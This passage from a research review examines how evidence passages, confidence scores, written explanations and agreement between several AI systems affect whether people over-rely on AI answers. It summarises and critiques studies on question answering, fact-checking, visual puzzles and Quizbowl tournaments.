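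The summary and the sentence each took about 15 seconds to hear, but people were 4.3 points less accurate with the summary (p < .01). The researchers suggest that the summary packed in too much information. People may also have been less willing to rely on a paraphrase, since the assistant introduced it as a summary and the sentence as evidence it had found.

Participants' ratings did not reflect most of these differences. At least 80 per cent of people in every group shown a confidence score found the responses helpful, whether or not they also saw evidence.

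### Questions that need two texts

A passage can support part of an answer but leave out what the user needs to check the rest. Goyal, Briakou and colleagues studied this in *What Else Do I Need to Know?* (2023) using HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two Wikipedia texts. In one example, the question was which non-Swedish actress starred in *The Light Between Oceans*, and the system answered Alicia Vikander. Readers could see from the text about the film that she was in it, but they needed a second text to learn that she is Swedish.

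The system was a BERT model trained on SQuAD, which often answered such questions from one text by using a shortcut or something it had learned in training. The researchers chose questions on which its answer stayed the same when it received the second text too. They analysed judgements from 95 people, each of whom saw ten answers, seven right and three wrong, and knew that the system was right 70 per cent of the time. Everyone saw the text that contained the true answer. One group saw nothing else, and the other three saw one of these additions:

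- the second text needed to check the answer
- a second text that was sometimes the needed one and sometimes an irrelevant one on a similar topic
- the needed text, with the key sentences highlighted in both texts.

Participants did not see the model's confidence. Seeing it would have given them little information, because the researchers used only answers with confidence scores between 55 and 65 per cent.

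| | One text | Both needed texts |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 89% | 88% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 61% | 47% |
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| User confidence when judging correctly, out of 5 | 4.05 | 4.49 |
| User confidence when judging wrongly, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.89 |

When people saw only one text, they accepted most wrong answers even though they often could not check them. One participant noticed that an article covered only one of the two games in a question, but accepted the answer with certainty because the AI was usually right.

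The second text reduced over-reliance by 14 percentage points (p = .01) without making people reject more correct answers. The rise in overall accuracy was not significant (p = .14), partly because only three answers in ten were wrong.

People with both texts were also more confident in both their correct and their wrong judgements. Goyal and colleagues call both increases significant, but the p-values they report (.08 for correct judgements and .03 for wrong ones) do not meet their own threshold of .01. The .08 may be a misprint, since the standard errors imply a much smaller value.

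They see users' higher confidence in wrong judgements as a danger, and it could be one if people stop looking for further evidence. But users' confidence also became a better guide to which judgements were correct, as the difference in confidence between correct and wrong ones grew from 0.42 to 0.70 standard deviations.

Adding highlights had no measurable effect. People accepted 46 per cent of wrong answers with highlights and 47 per cent without them, and their confidence in wrong judgements was almost the same (3.86 and 3.89). The highlights were sentences that the people who built the dataset had marked as needed to answer each question, not attributions, so unfaithful highlights cannot explain the result. But each group had only about 24 people, who each saw three wrong answers, so the study cannot rule out a change in over-reliance of roughly 15 percentage points in either direction.

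Readers may want highlights anyway. In the experiment by González and colleagues, 40 per cent of those who read the long passages and gave usable feedback asked for key items to be highlighted. Highlights may mainly save time. *HoT* (2025), which tested a method that marks key facts in a language model's step-by-step answers, found that people checked marked answers about 25 per cent faster, but the marks also tended to make them believe an answer was right.

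### Checking an answer

In their preprint, González and colleagues suggest that evidence helped because it gave people new knowledge, while highlights on a review mark words the reader can already see. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes more generally that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer.

In one of their examples, the question is where Albert Einstein was born, and a sentence from a reliable source saying he was born in Ulm answers it. In another, a film review praises the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible. If a model classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise, the highlights may accurately show what influenced the model, but a reader has to read the rest of the review to discover that the classification is wrong.

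Unlike an attribution, which is evidence about the model, a passage is evidence about the answer. For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider it less important for an explanation to be faithful to the model than to help people check the answer. A sentence stating Einstein's birthplace is just as useful for that check when the model found the answer another way.

An explanation can make an AI's answer easier to check without adding new information. Suppose an AI claims that there is a way through a maze. The user can see the whole maze, but finding a route may take a long time. If the AI draws its route, the user only has to check that it does not cross a wall. Similarly, highlights in a long document could show the reader where to find the sentence that settles the question.

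To support their theory, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five of them, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In the other 24, explanations brought no clear gain of this kind. But Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, and some of their choices are debatable. They count the trivia game as allowing verification, although the most useful display for experts was highlights on the question, which cannot confirm an answer. They also include the experiment by González and colleagues, which had no group working without the system and so cannot show that people did better with it than alone.

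The mixed-text group in Goyal and colleagues' study provides a better test because the same people saw needed and irrelevant texts in random order. They judged 78 per cent of answers correctly with a needed text and 65 per cent with an irrelevant one (p = .01). This difference suggests that the content of the texts mattered, and that adding any text did not simply make the system look more trustworthy.

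However, most of this difference came from correct answers. People accepted 93 per cent of these with a needed passage and 74 per cent with an irrelevant one. For wrong answers, the rates were 53 and 60 per cent, which did not differ significantly. An irrelevant passage can therefore make people doubt a correct answer.

If the drawn route in the maze example crosses a wall, there may still be another way through. Likewise, a passage that does not support an answer does not prove the answer wrong, because the supporting fact may be elsewhere.

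*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect when people saw only parts of a document. Participants checked facts that the language model GPT-OSS-20B had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30 per cent of the facts were wrong. One group of 54 people saw the full article, and another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the model's answer. Neither group saw a confidence score.

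People with the paragraphs took 33 seconds per correct judgement, compared with 46 for people with the full article. They were about as accurate (83.1 and 85.7 per cent, not a significant difference), but they accepted fewer answers. The reported averages imply that they accepted about 84 per cent of right answers and 19 per cent of wrong ones, compared with 91 and 26 per cent with the full article. The difference between the rates for right and wrong answers is 65 points in both cases, so the paragraphs made people more cautious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People seemed to do better with the full article on answers that combined several facts, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .08).

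### Passages that seem to support a wrong answer

If people used passages only to check answers, they should rarely accept an answer that the passage contradicts or fails to support. González and colleagues examined the wrong answers that people often accepted when shown supporting passages, and found that the same set of about 30 per cent of the questions accounted for most of these mistakes.

In 60 to 65 per cent of these cases, the evidence made the answer seem plausible without confirming it. When asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system answered Saint Anthony of Padua with 37 per cent confidence. Its evidence gave his birth name and described him as a Portuguese friar, but did not mention adoptive parents. The right answer is Saint William of Perth. Many people accepted Saint Anthony, although the score meant the answer was probably wrong and the evidence gave them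 no reason to think otherwise.

Another 30 to 35 per cent of the errors involved words shared by the question and the evidence. For a question about the number of teams in baseball's National League, the system answered 30 with 60 per cent confidence. The sentence it cited begins "A total of 30 teams play in the National League", but goes on to include the American League and give 15 teams for each. People who stopped reading at the matching words missed the correct answer later in the sentence.

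The preprint describes a third kind of error, which made up 3 to 5 per cent of the total and depended on what people already believed. When asked where the longest bone in the body is found, the system answered "femur" with 17 per cent confidence. The femur is the longest bone, so the answer sounds right, but it names the bone instead of giving its location.

The baseball example shows that people may not check an answer even when they can. Participants in Pafla and colleagues' experiment also had the passage in front of them and often made the same mistake. To verify an answer, people have to compare the evidence with every part of the question, but they may think they have done so after seeing a few matching words.

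The Saint Anthony example is a different kind of failure, because the evidence contained nothing people could use to check the answer. They seem to have treated a text about the person named in the answer as support for it. Goyal and colleagues' materials include a similar case. One question was which actor from the first episode of *Blackadder* also played Captain Darling. The system wrongly chose Rowan Atkinson, and the irrelevant text was a biography confirming that he had starred in the series. The text needed to check the answer named Tim McInnerny as the actor who played Darling.

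Checking whether a passage is about the right person or contains matching words is a reasonable shortcut when most passages that look relevant support the answer. This could explain how evidence made people more accurate on average but left them open to particular errors. In the experiment by González and colleagues, the shortcut would have worked for every right answer, because the researchers had removed right answers that lacked proper support.

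It is unclear how often the evidence caused the errors. The researchers selected questions on which people with evidence had often been wrong, but did not report how often people who heard only the confidence score accepted the same answers. Some people may have accepted Saint Anthony because they had heard of him. Every group judged the same questions, so the researchers could compare how often people accepted each wrong answer with and without evidence. If the passages were misleading, people who saw them should have accepted answers like Saint Anthony more often than people who had only the score, even though evidence reduced over-reliance overall.

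## Explanations and stated certainty from language-model advisers

Chatbots can explain their answers in fluent prose and state how certain they are. They also rarely decline to answer, and an answer can change what people do even without an explanation or confidence score.

### When an AI answer replaces "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could decline to answer any question. Some had access to advice from the language model Step 3.5 Flash, which almost always got these questions wrong.

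Participants chose whether to ask for advice in the first four experiments, but in the fifth the advice appeared automatically. Some groups earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
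| Second | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with the AI almost never declined to answer, whether or not they had asked for advice. They were also much more confident in the third experiment, the only one that measured user confidence. When accuracy earned no money, confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it. When accuracy earned money, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5. The people who declined to answer don't explain this gap. Even if they had all reported zero confidence, confidence in the remaining answers in the unpaid group without the AI would have averaged only about 36.

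With these payoffs, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above one half. In the fourth experiment, paid participants without the AI were right on about 46 per cent of the questions they answered, close to breaking even. Those with the AI were right on about 17 per cent and lost an average of 6 cents per question. Payment did make people more careful. They asked for advice an average of 4.53 times out of six, compared with 5.27 without payment, and declined to answer a little more often.

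Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants did not see the model's record on such questions, and someone who has found chatbots good at film trivia has some reason to prefer an answer to no answer. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered the same questions correctly, except for the hardest one. The more worrying result is that people with the AI gave fewer right answers than people without it, so the advice must have replaced some answers they would have got right.

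The scoring may exaggerate this loss slightly. On a question about what vehicle a character drives, the researchers accepted "a car" but presumably rejected the model's more specific answer, a Fiat 500. No group saw an explanation or the model's confidence, so the experiments do not show whether a low confidence score would have made people willing to say "I don't know" again.

### Confidence before and after an explanation

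Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed people an answer and then its explanation to separate the effects of the two. Their 27 participants solved up to 16 visual puzzles from the RAVEN collection. Each puzzle shows eight panels of shapes that follow hidden rules, and the solver chooses the missing ninth from eight options.

Participants first chose an answer alone and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They could revise both after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. For one block of puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answer and a written explanation. For the other, DCNet, a neural network trained on these puzzles, supplied the answer, and a heat map showed which parts of the panels had affected its score.

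| | Accuracy | User confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Participants became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation (p = .010), which did not improve their accuracy. The explanation's effects did not clearly depend on whether the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, participants' accuracy was 33.7 per cent both before and after the explanation.

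These averages combine written explanations with heat maps, so they do not show that fluent prose in particular raised confidence. The rise was also small, and a third chance to think about the puzzle might have had the same effect. Everyone saw an explanation at the last step, so there was no control group that reconsidered its answers without one to test this possibility.

Users relied on the AI more when they were less confident in their own first answers. When the AI disagreed with them, the least confident users adopted its answer 82 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the most confident.

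### Explanations and probabilities compared

In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues assigned 100 people to five groups of 20. One group worked without AI, and another saw only the AI's answer. The other three groups saw the answer with either a written explanation, a heat map or the model's probabilities for all eight options, one type per group. Each person attempted ten puzzles, and the AI was right on six of them.

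The researchers measured how often people followed the AI's right answers (agreement) and how often they replaced a wrong one with the right one (recovery). Since the AI was right 60 per cent of the time,

accuracy = .6 × agreement + .4 × recovery

With written explanations, agreement was 84.2 per cent and recovery 16.2 per cent, which gives an accuracy of 57.0 per cent. With probabilities, agreement was 75.8 per cent and recovery 37.5 per cent, which gives 60.5 per cent. People without AI solved only 24.6 per cent of the puzzles. All four groups with AI did much better, but accuracy did not differ significantly between them.

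Participants corrected about 13 of 80 errors with explanations and about 30 of 80 with probabilities. A test across all four groups with AI just missed significance (p = .055), but groups of 20 are too small to show that the displays work equally well. The displays also came from different models, with Claude writing the explanations and DCNet supplying the probabilities. The researchers chose puzzles separately for each model so that both would be right six times out of ten, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles.

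Low recovery does not necessarily mean over-reliance either, because with eight options a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and then choose another wrong one. If people ignored the AI's errors and solved those puzzles themselves, their recovery should be near the 24.6 per cent that people achieved without help. Recovery with probabilities was well above this, perhaps because the list showed people which option the model ranked second, as the guesses did in Feng and Boyd-Graber's trivia game.

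Cohen and colleagues also calculated the effect of having software use the probabilities to choose between the AI's answer and the person's. Their rule accepts the AI's answer if its probability is more than 10 percentage points above that of the second most probable option, and otherwise keeps the person's answer. Applied to the responses of the 20 people who had seen probabilities, the rule raised accuracy to 69.5 per cent. Recovery fell slightly, to 31.2 per cent, but agreement rose to 95.0 per cent, so the whole gain came from overruling people who had rejected right answers.

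### The opposite result on law-school questions

A third experiment used ten questions from the LSAT, the law-school admission test that Bansal and colleagues had also used. ChatGPT-5 gave the answers, and again six of the ten were right. Each group had 20 people.

| Display | Agreement | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
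| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

This time, the model's written explanations worked best. People who saw them were significantly more accurate than every other group (p < .001) and more accurate than the AI, which scored 60 per cent. They also corrected the most errors, but the evidence for that is less certain because the paper prints the same test statistics for error correction as for accuracy, probably by mistake in copying.

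The explanations may have succeeded because of their content. The researchers had asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences on each of the four options. If participants saw all of these, they had a description of the right answer even when the AI chose a wrong one. Adaptive explanation was meant to do something similar by presenting the case for the AI's second choice.

The probabilities may have failed because they were a poor guide to which answers were right. ChatGPT-5 wrote its probabilities out when asked, while DCNet's came from a softmax over its scores, and the researchers calibrated neither set. According to an earlier version of the paper, the chatbot often gave its chosen answer a very high probability whether or not that answer was right.

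Neither comparison can measure a joint effect, because no group saw an explanation and probabilities together.

### How the researchers revised their conclusion

The earlier version described a "persuasion paradox", in which fluent explanations make people more confident and more reliant on AI without improving their decisions, and sometimes worsen them. It presented the automatic rule as a promising alternative. It also proposed that explanations had failed on the visual puzzles because turning sentences back into spatial relations strained readers' memory, but none of the experiments measured this.

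In the revised version, Cohen and colleagues conclude that no form of support is best for every task and that designers should match the display to the task. They describe the difference in recovery on the visual puzzles as not significant and treat the automatic rule only as a benchmark.

The new conclusion fits the results better, since a 24-point gain on the LSAT is hard to reconcile with a general warning about written explanations. But the two comparisons also differed in the models, the number of options, the source of the probabilities and what the explanations covered. Any of these could have reversed the result, so designers cannot yet use the type of task to predict which display will help.

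### Written explanations and computed attributions

The heat maps and written explanations in the puzzle experiments came from very different procedures. To make a heat map, the researchers covered one small square of a panel at a time and measured the change in DCNet's score for its answer:

Δ = |s_original − s_covered|

A large Δ means that the covered area affected the score. The formula takes the absolute value, so the map does not show whether the area counted for or against the answer.

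The researchers asked Claude for its best choice and three or four lines of reasoning, which served as the explanation. For some puzzles, they also included the number of shapes in the prompt because Claude had trouble counting them. A written explanation like this can give a sound reason for choosing a panel without describing the computation that led Claude to choose it.

If a written explanation described that computation, it should help people predict what the model will do next. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. When they saw its explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. The explanations may not have reflected how GPT-4 worked, or they may have done so in a way that people could not use.

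Fok and Weld pointed out that an explanation does not have to be faithful to help someone check an answer. This may be why the explanations worked on the LSAT. But a model can argue just as fluently for a wrong answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an earlier study in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones.

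### Explaining why a fact-checker is uncertain

Most written explanations support the model's answer. An explanation of the model's uncertainty could instead show users the reasons for doubt. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this with 208 people and an AI fact-checker. The final version of the study is a chapter of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

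The language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct checked a claim against two documents. The researchers measured its uncertainty from the probabilities P(y) it assigned to three verdicts: true, false and not enough information.

uncertainty = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

This quantity, called entropy, is zero when the model puts all its probability on one verdict and highest when it divides the probability equally. It measures the model's uncertainty, which differs from the chance that its verdict is wrong.

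The uncertainty explanations combined a computed part with a written part, using a method called CLUE:

1. The method looks for pairs of phrases that affect the model's certainty. It compares the claim with each document, and the two documents with each other.
2. It labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
3. The model receives these pairs with three worked examples and writes an explanation of how each pair affects its certainty.

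The researchers then lightly edited the texts to make their structure and length similar, and added the phrases or certainty figure where the model had left them out. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) introduced the method and reports that its explanations track a model's uncertainty more faithfully than explanations from a prompt without the phrase pairs.

An explanation that tracks the model closely can be harder to follow. One claim was that a windmill might never generate as much energy as went into building it. The model classified this as false with 31 per cent certainty. Its explanation first cited a headline denying that a professor had said so, which raised the model's certainty. It then cited a fragment of the same headline, "will 'never generate' the energy invested", as agreeing with the claim, which lowered the model's certainty. A reader can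 see that the fragment is part of the denial. Some participants found such explanations contradictory and confusing.

### What participants had to decide

Each participant judged eight claims and saw the verdict and its certainty for each one. One group also saw uncertainty explanations, and another saw explanations of the verdict in which the model summarised or quoted the documents. The third group saw a sentence repeating the verdict and the certainty instead of an explanation. All participants could open the two documents.

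The system judged whether a claim was true, rather than finding an answer as in ordinary question answering, and participants chose between using its verdict and doing more research. In a pilot, the researchers had asked people whether the claims were true, but some read the documents and ignored the AI. Changing the question and adding a five-minute limit drew attention back to the AI. With the new question, choosing more research did not necessarily mean rejecting the verdict, since a careful person might want to do more research even when the verdict was right.

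The AI was correct on half the claims. Its certainty was above 50 per cent for half of its correct verdicts and half of its incorrect ones, so the certainty score was no use for telling which verdicts were correct.

| Share of verdicts used | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| AI wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| High certainty | 57.9% | 65.6% | 64.5% |
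| Low certainty | 45.7% | 50.0% | 43.8% |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on overall reliance (p = .164) or over-reliance (p = .307). All three groups made good decisions 68 to 70 per cent of the time, where a good decision means using a right verdict or doing more research on a wrong one. People used wrong verdicts 7 percentage points less often with uncertainty explanations than with verdict explanations. The reported test implies a 95 per cent interval from about 17 points less often to 2 points more often, so a useful difference remains possible.

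People were more likely to use verdicts with high certainty, and explanations did not significantly change this effect (p = .749). The gap in use between high-certainty and low-certainty verdicts was 21 points without an explanation, 16 with verdict explanations and 12 with uncertainty explanations. A larger study might find that explanations make people pay less attention to the certainty score, but the differences in this one could be due to chance.

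### User confidence, trust and the documents

Participants were also more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but only by about 0.25 points on the seven-point scale. The level of certainty accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation left after setting aside the other factors (partial eta squared = .12). The type of explanation did not significantly affect user confidence (p = .652).

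Some of the effect may come from the claims rather than the score, because each claim had a fixed level of certainty and there were only four claims at each level. A rumour about a satanic-themed hotel opening in Texas, which had a high score, may be easier to judge than a claim that a scone can supply a third of a day's calories, which had a low one. Showing the same claim with different scores would separate the two causes, much as the screenshot experiment did for chatbot answers.

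The results on trust are hard to interpret. Warren and colleagues report that, overall, people who trusted the AI more also used more of its verdicts (r = .425), but they report a negative correlation within each of the three groups. The groups' averages were too similar for both results to be right.

Explanations led people to read less. In the group without them, 83 per cent opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55 per cent of those who saw uncertainty explanations and 57 per cent of those who saw verdict explanations. Yet over-reliance did not rise significantly, perhaps because the explanations quoted or summarised the relevant parts of the documents. People used the AI's verdict 50 per cent of the time when they said they had relied on the documents and 64 per cent when they had not. They may have become more sceptical as they read, or turned to the documents because they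 already had doubts.

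## Expert trivia teams choosing between two AI partners

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied how experienced trivia players used two AI systems at two Quizbowl tournaments in June 2025. Each system gave its own answer, confidence score and explanation. Every team saw all three together, so the study can't separate their effects. Feng and Boyd-Graber, in their earlier trivia experiment, had varied the displays at random.

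### The tournament

Twenty-three players formed nine teams and played 24 matches. Each team picked two AI partners, which contestants in an earlier competition had built from models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek V3. The paper reports 16 AI agents, probably because each of the eight systems described in its appendix has one agent for each of the game's two kinds of question. The agents' accuracy ranged from 30 to 80 per cent.

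In the first kind of question, any player or AI could interrupt to answer. The team that answered correctly then received a bonus question in three parts, each worth ten points. For each part, the players took three steps:

1. They agreed on an answer without help.
2. They saw both AIs' answers, confidence scores and written explanations.
3. They kept their answer, adopted one of the AIs' answers or gave a new one.

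One part asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, and the players said nitrogen. One AI, RodeRunner, reasoned correctly apart from an arithmetic mistake and answered carbon with 93 per cent confidence. The other, Magicarp, answered nitrogen with 87 per cent confidence and explained it clearly. The team correctly kept nitrogen. Choosing the more confident AI would have lost them ten points, but they could check the explanations by counting from boron, element 5, to fluorine, element 9.

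These explanations were text, not attributions, and nobody tested whether they reflected how the AIs reached their answers. In one system, Claude 3.5 Haiku proposed the answer and a different model, Command-R, wrote the explanation.

### How well the teams did

The researchers recorded 1,440 decisions on bonus questions.

| | Share of decisions |
|---|---|
| Team's first answer right | 42.8% |
| Randomly chosen AI partner right | 59.4% |
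| At least one AI partner right | 77.6% |
| Team or at least one AI partner right | 81.2% |
| Team's final answer right | 81.7% |

The share of questions that teams finally answered correctly was slightly higher than the share where the team or at least one AI had been right at first. This was possible because teams sometimes worked out a right answer that neither they nor the AIs had originally given.

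Gor and colleagues counted over-reliance when a team gave up its own correct answer for an AI's wrong one, which happened in 1.7 per cent of 666 cases, or about 11. They counted under-reliance when a team kept a wrong answer although an AI had offered the correct one, which happened in 3.9 per cent of 998 cases, or about 39. These counts are approximate because the two case totals add up to 1,664, more than the number of decisions in the study.

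The over-reliance rate is low partly because teams rarely had much reason to abandon a correct answer. In 604 of the 666 cases, at least one AI gave the same answer as the team. In the other 62, neither AI gave the team's answer, and teams abandoned their correct answer about eight times (12.9 per cent).

Neither rate counts a team that replaced one wrong answer with another. When players did not know the answer and had to work out which AI did, they chose correctly 83.3 per cent of the time. About half of all decisions came from teams that had no answer or were unsure of theirs. These teams adopted an AI's answer 96.3 per cent of the time, and the AI was right in 73.4 per cent of these cases. Many of the remaining adoptions would count as over-reliance if the term meant accepting any wrong answer. However, the paper describes no penalty for wrong answers to bonus questions, so a team with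 no answer had little to lose by guessing.

Errors fell from 28 to 18 per cent over the bonus rounds. The researchers see this as evidence that teams learned to use the AIs, though the rounds had different themes and the later questions may have suited the players better.

Teams also had to decide whether to let an AI answer the first kind of question alone. One AI interrupted a description of a large-headed man in a colourful top hat to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90 per cent confidence. The right answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI. The team had lost trust in the AI after a confident error, as participants did in Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game. The researchers estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have without muting, but 73 per cent of muting decisions came later than ideal.

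### What teams went by when they changed their answers

One of the researchers, an experienced trivia player, watched recordings of the matches and noted what teams seemed to base their revisions on. The paper's main text and appendix give slightly different results.

| Basis for the choice | Share of revisions, main text | Share of revisions, appendix | Final answer right, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
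| Agreement between the AIs | 54.8% | 55.0% | 100% |
| Players' own knowledge | 35.0% | 33.9% | 90.9% |
| Explanation | 4.4% | 4.4% | 83.3% |
| Confidence score | 2.2% | 1.6% | 54.5% |
| AI's reputation | 2.0% | 1.9% | 69.2% |
| No clear basis | 1.5% | 3.2% | 50.0% |

According to the appendix, teams made only about 11 choices based on confidence among 682 revisions, and about six were right. The main text gives the accuracy of these choices as 52.3 per cent, barely better than chance, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28 to 79 per cent.

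Players may not have mentioned everything that influenced them. A high score could have made an answer more attractive even if the team discussed only the explanation. Two judges checked whether answers were correct, but the paper does not mention a second person coding the teams' reasons.

### Comparing confidence scores from different systems

Even if each AI gives higher confidence scores to answers it is more likely to get right, the scores of two AIs may not be comparable. Suppose one AI is right 60 per cent of the time when it states 93 per cent confidence, and another is right 80 per cent of the time when it states 87 per cent. A user who knows this should choose the answer with the lower score, but players had no record of how often their AI partners were right at a given confidence when they started working with them.

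The tournament's systems also produced their scores in different ways. Some used one model for the answer, score and explanation, while another had separate models for scoring and calibration. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the way researchers measure a model's stated confidence and its token probabilities can change which looks better, even when the answers are the same.

Gor and colleagues recommend putting different models' scores on a common scale. That would help, but calibration alone would not be enough. If each AI gave every answer a score equal to its own overall accuracy, both would be perfectly calibrated, but a team that chose the higher score would always choose the same AI, even when only the other was right.

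The tournament may also make confidence scores look less useful than they usually are. Its questions were meant to exploit AI's weaknesses, and some led AIs to make confident errors. The organisers' page, QANTA's *2025 Competition Results*, reports that clues about Clara Schumann's music led AIs to guess Liszt or Chopin with high confidence. Teams also probably turned to the scores mainly when they could not decide from their own knowledge, so they would have used the scores for the hardest choices.

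### When agreement is good evidence

Two AIs that give the same answer are more convincing than one, and often they should be. How much their agreement is worth depends on how often they make the same mistake. Suppose each AI is right with probability a, independently of the other, and two wrong answers match with probability m. Then

P(right | the AIs agree) = a² / [a² + (1 − a)² × m]

If a is .6, close to the tournament average, a shared answer is right 98 per cent of the time when m is .05 but only 72 per cent of the time when m is .87.

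The higher value of m comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Trivia questions allow many more wrong answers, so m should be lower, but models can still share misconceptions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more among accurate models and among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Six of the eight systems in the tournament used OpenAI models for bonus questions.

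### Did agreement ever mislead the teams?

The paper's results for cases where the two AIs agreed seem inconsistent. Its table of revisions shows that teams were always right when they followed two AIs that agreed, but its text reports that over-reliance exceeded 10 per cent when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer.

The perfect record is partly due to how the researchers selected cases. They left out revisions for which neither the team nor either AI had the right answer, so the table excludes any case in which a team replaced its wrong answer with a different wrong answer that both AIs had given. Following the AIs when they agreed could count as an error only if the team gave up a right answer to do so.

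The appendix also counts every eligible revision in which a team adopted the AIs' shared answer as following agreement, whatever the players said. Some players may have recognised the answer and would have adopted it even if only one AI had given it. The 55 per cent is therefore an upper limit on how often agreement was the reason for a revision.

The claim about over-reliance does not fit the paper's own breakdown of errors, which shows no over-reliance in 421 cases where the AIs agreed. All 11 or so errors came when the AIs disagreed. The figure of more than 10 per cent probably refers to the 62 cases in which neither AI supported the team's right answer, whether or not the AIs agreed. One of QANTA's examples fits this description. The right answer was Luxembourg City, but the AIs suggested Bonn and Brussels, and teams that had discussed Luxembourg moved towards those suggestions.

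In most of the 421 cases, the AIs must have agreed with the team as well as with each other, because the team had no AI support in at most 62 cases. The tournament therefore provides little evidence about how experts respond when two AIs agree on a wrong answer.

### Agreement with the team

Teams had more trouble when one AI repeated their wrong answer and the other gave the right one. They kept the wrong answer in 20 of 31 such cases (64.5 per cent). These 20 cases account for about half of all under-reliance. Confident teams kept the wrong answer in 17 of 21 cases (81 per cent), and unsure teams in 3 of 10 (30 per cent).

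Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the 20 errors may have come from a sensible policy of keeping an answer that one AI shares. Their breakdown implies at least 183 cases in which exactly one AI supported a team's right answer. A team that always kept its answer when only one AI agreed would have been right in at least 183 of 214 cases, or 86 per cent, counting only those in which the team or the other AI was right.

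### Experiments on agreement

Experiments give clearer evidence that agreement can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 people make predictions with advice from one, three or five AIs, each right 70 per cent of the time. Each AI's advice came with a short explanation that GPT-4o wrote from the three facts with the highest SHAP scores.

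In one task, participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They answered, saw the AIs' advice, and could then change their answer. The table shows the results for a panel of three AIs when the participant disagreed with the majority.

| | All three AIs agreed | One AI dissented |
|---|---|---|
| People adopted the majority's right answer | 90% | 46% |
| People kept their own right answer against a wrong majority | 21% | 60% |

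A single dissenter made people more independent, which helped when the majority was wrong but hurt when it was right. The expert trivia teams kept their correct answer in about 87 per cent of the 62 cases where neither AI supported it. But they had specialist knowledge, and the two AIs had often given different wrong answers, so the comparison does not show that experts resist unanimous advice.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, went further by making agreement between the AI's verdicts uninformative. They had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, and showed them GPT-5.1's overall verdict based on each car's photographs and specifications. Half of the participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75 per cent of the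 time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed.

Seeing the separate verdicts raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8 to 74.7 per cent and of wrong advice from 58.1 to 64.2 per cent, but made people no better at telling right advice from wrong. The displays changed people's decisions only when the verdicts agreed, so disagreement did not make people more careful. Participants were not necessarily careless, since agreement usually carries some information and nobody had told them that it carried none here.

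### Explanations that people chose

To find out what made explanations convincing, Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of each one. Software calculated 49 of them, such as length, readability and the number of words shared with the question. GPT-4o rated the other eight, including how well the explanation reflected an understanding of the question and whether it cited specific clues.

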